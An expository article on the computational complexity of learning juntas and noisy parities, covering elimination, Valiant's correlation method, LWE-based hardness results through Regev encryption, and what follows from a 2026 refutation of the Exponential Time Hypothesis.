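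The times d^t and d^(ω(s − t)) are equal when t = ωs/(ω + 1), which gives a total time of about d^(0.704s).

Most juntas are much easier than this. If we fill in the truth table for 20 relevant bits by coin flips, there is a more than 98% chance that every relevant bit correlates with the label on its own. This always holds for functions that never decrease when a bit changes from 0 to 1.

The difficulty also disappears if the learner can choose its inputs. If two inputs have different labels and the learner changes one into the other a bit at a time, the label must change at some step, and the bit changed at that step is relevant. The learner can find such a bit among 1,000 with ten queries by using binary search along this path. A survey by Rocco Servedio, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), gives a total time polynomial in d and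 2^s for this setting.

### Why noise defeats elimination

Suppose each label of a parity is wrong with probability 10%. Gaussian elimination adds equations together, and their errors accumulate. A sum of k equations is correct with probability

½ + ½ · 0.8^k,

which is 55% for ten equations and indistinguishable from a coin flip for a hundred. With 1,000 unknowns, elimination typically adds hundreds. Choosing 1,000 examples and hoping that all their labels are correct works with probability 10⁻⁴⁶.

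The noise hardly changes the number of samples needed, which remains of order d even if s is unknown. But the fastest known algorithm for parities of any length, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes time 2^(O(d/log d)). It uses a very large number of examples so that it can cancel unknowns while adding only a few equations. In *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning*, Bshouty and Haddad (2024) call it a long-standing open problem whether the exponent can be made substantially smaller. They also show that a fast method for estimating even the number of relevant coordinates, to within a suitable factor, would lead to fast algorithms for learning parities.

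Other learning problems are equally hard. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (Beretta, 2025) studies how to learn a probability distribution over ±1 vectors that depends on only s coordinates, from unlabelled samples. The inputs of noisy parity examples with label +1 have such a distribution, so an algorithm that learns these distributions also solves noisy parity. Beretta also proves the converse for noise rates close to one half. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) assumes that sparse noisy parity is hard and derives a lower bound of d^(Ω(s)) on the running time for a variant of junta learning in which the learner must also test its assumptions about the data.

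### Matrix multiplication

Exhaustive search still works with noise, but *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* (Valiant, 2012) gives a faster method. Suppose the label is the parity of three entries, and each entry is +1 with probability 1/2 + 1/√d, slightly more often than −1. For d = 1,000 and no noise, the average of x_ix_j over the examples with label +1 is about 0.067 if both entries are relevant and about 0.004 otherwise. Slightly more than order d examples are enough to tell these cases apart. Noise only shrinks the gap, by a fifth if 10% of the labels are wrong.

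The learner can get this bias from uniformly random inputs. By chance, many examples have more +1s than −1s, and the learner can select examples that together are statistically almost identical to biased data.

The averages for the roughly d²/2 pairs are the entries of a single matrix product, so fast matrix multiplication computes them all in about d^2.4 steps. Computing them one at a time would take about d³ steps, no better than trying all triples. For a longer parity, the learner first forms all products of s/3 entries, which makes the target a product of three inputs again. The time is then d^(ωs/3), where ω < 2.4 is the exponent of matrix multiplication, so it is below d^(0.8s).

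A reduction by Feldman and co-authors extends this result to noisy juntas. The label of a junta correlates with at least one parity (a product of some of its relevant entries), so it resembles a very noisy version of that parity. Valiant's method also reduces the time the noise-free algorithm takes to search for correlations from d^t to d^(ωt/3). Balancing this against d^(ω(s − t)) gives t = 3s/4 and a total time of d^(ωs/4), which is less than d^(0.6s).

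The table leaves out fixed powers of d and factors that depend only on s. The last column shows how much the main factor grows when d increases tenfold, for s = 10.

| Target, uniform inputs | Method | Main factor in the time | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free parity | Gaussian elimination | d³ | 1,000 |
| Noise-free junta | Exhaustive search | d^s | 10¹⁰ |
| Noise-free junta | Mossel and colleagues | d^(0.704s) | 10⁷ |
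| Noise-free junta | Valiant | d^(0.6s) | 10⁶ |
| Noisy parity or junta | Valiant | d^(0.8s) | 10⁸ |

Beretta and *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (February 2026) still give 0.6 and 0.8 as the best exponents. All of these methods keep s in the exponent of d.

### Arbitrary inputs and learning with errors

For arbitrary input distributions, there is now strong evidence that no algorithm can avoid this. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) derives lower bounds on running time from the learning with errors (LWE) problem, which underlies much of modern cryptography. An LWE instance in dimension m consists of many pairs. The first element of each pair is a random list of m whole numbers modulo q, and the second is the inner product of that list with a fixed secret list, with a small random error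 added. The task is to distinguish these pairs from pairs whose second element is uniformly random.

Noisy parity is the analogous problem for q = 2. Vardi takes q = m², uses base-two logarithms, and considers two assumptions.

- **No algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(o(m)).** Then no polynomial-time algorithm learns juntas if s grows faster than log log d · log log log d.
- **No algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(O(m^β)), for some fixed β between 1/2 and 1.** Then the same holds if s is at least of order (log d)^(1/β − 1) · (log log d)².

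The second assumption is weaker and its threshold is higher. For β = 2/3, the threshold is √(log d) · (log log d)². Both thresholds grow more slowly than log d.

The stronger assumption also gives a bound on the time itself. Learning juntas with log d relevant bits cannot take time

d^(o(log d/(log log d)²)),

while exhaustive search takes d^(O(log d)). The two exponents therefore differ only by a factor of about (log log d)². An earlier proof by Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson showed that juntas with log d relevant bits are hard, but it relied on two less established assumptions. Vardi used AI tools, mainly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to help develop the new results.

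These statements describe growth and give no useful bound for a problem of ordinary size. For a million inputs, log d/(log log d)² is only about 1.1. Ignoring constants, the threshold for β = 2/3 falls below log d only when d exceeds 2^65,536.

### Turning decryption into a junta

The proof uses an encryption scheme by Oded Regev in which the LWE pairs are the public key. To encrypt a bit, anyone can add a random selection of the pairs, and add q/2 to the second entry of the sum if the bit is 1. Someone who knows the secret can subtract its inner product with the first entry, which leaves a sum of small errors, plus q/2 if the bit is 1. With q = 144, q/2 is 72, so a remainder of 5 means the bit is 0 and a remainder of 70 means it is 1.

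Anyone can produce labelled examples by encrypting random bits. The input is the encrypted message, the label is the bit, and the target function is decryption with the secret key. A learner that can predict the bit in a new encrypted message can be used to solve LWE, because its predictions are usually right on real LWE pairs but hardly better than chance on random pairs, where the encrypted message contains almost no information about the bit.

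Decryption normally depends on all m numbers in the message. To make it depend on fewer inputs, Vardi divides these numbers into blocks of length t. For each block, a table lists the contribution to the inner product for every possible value of the matching part of the secret. The tables do not require knowing the secret, but decryption has to read only one entry from each. For m = 12 and q = 144, the choices are:

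| Block length t | Table entries in total | Entries that decryption reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 12 |
| 2 | 124,416 | 6 |
| 3 | 11,943,936 | 4 |

Decryption also uses the second number of the message. Rounding all these values saves bits and is harmless because 0 and q/2 are far apart.

Longer blocks increase the total number of inputs but reduce the number that are relevant. The total can be as large as 2^(o(m)), and a polynomial-time learner would still contradict the stronger assumption. With tables close to this size, decryption depends on only about log m · log log m bits. Since log m is then close to log log d, this gives the first threshold.

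### What the lower bound covers

The learner may return any function it can evaluate efficiently, so the bound applies to neural networks of every architecture and to every polynomial-time training method. It holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations*, show that the targets can themselves be small networks. If the inputs are ±1, the hidden unit

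max(0, a₁x₁ + … + a_sx_s − (s − 1))

equals 1 when the relevant entries match the signs a₁, …, a_s and 0 otherwise. One unit for each row of the truth table is enough, so 1,024 units can represent any function of ten relevant entries, with at most one unit active on each input. Vardi's bounds therefore also apply to learning networks of this kind.

These results do not concern sample size. For a million inputs and nine relevant bits, about 4,700 examples are enough for exhaustive search to reach an error of 10% with probability 99%, under any input distribution, by the earlier bound.

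The bounds also depend on the unusual inputs that the encryption scheme produces. Vardi leaves open whether juntas are equally hard to learn from uniformly random inputs. The best known algorithms for that case take time d^(0.6s), but no result based on LWE rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for s = log d.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables, v. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm that takes roughly exp(v/√(log v)) time, as Aaronson (2026) describes.

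At least one lower bound for juntas relied on this hypothesis. Beretta cites a 2023 theorem by Koch, Strassle and Tan that learning juntas under arbitrary input distributions takes time d^(Ω(s)) if the randomised version of the hypothesis holds. With that assumption gone, the theorem no longer supports the bound. Juntas may still be hard to learn, because a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give a faster learner. Vardi's lower bound does not use the hypothesis, though its exponent is slightly smaller, of order s/(log s · log log d).

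The new 3-SAT algorithm does not appear to threaten the LWE assumptions either. With q = m², the secret alone has about 2m log m bits, so a direct translation into 3-SAT has at least that many variables. Even if it had no other variables, the exponent of the running time would be of order m√(log m), which is larger than m. A much faster 3-SAT algorithm could threaten the assumptions, because writing out all the LWE equations takes on the order of m² variables, up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm that ran in time 2^(v^0.4) on v variables would therefore solve LWE in time 2^(o(m)).

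A quantum algorithm that solved LWE efficiently would not by itself contradict Vardi's assumptions, which concern only ordinary computers. Simon (2026) proposed such an algorithm in August 2026, in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. Within days, Bernstein (2026) reported a computer-checked proof by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry that the algorithm takes exponential time.
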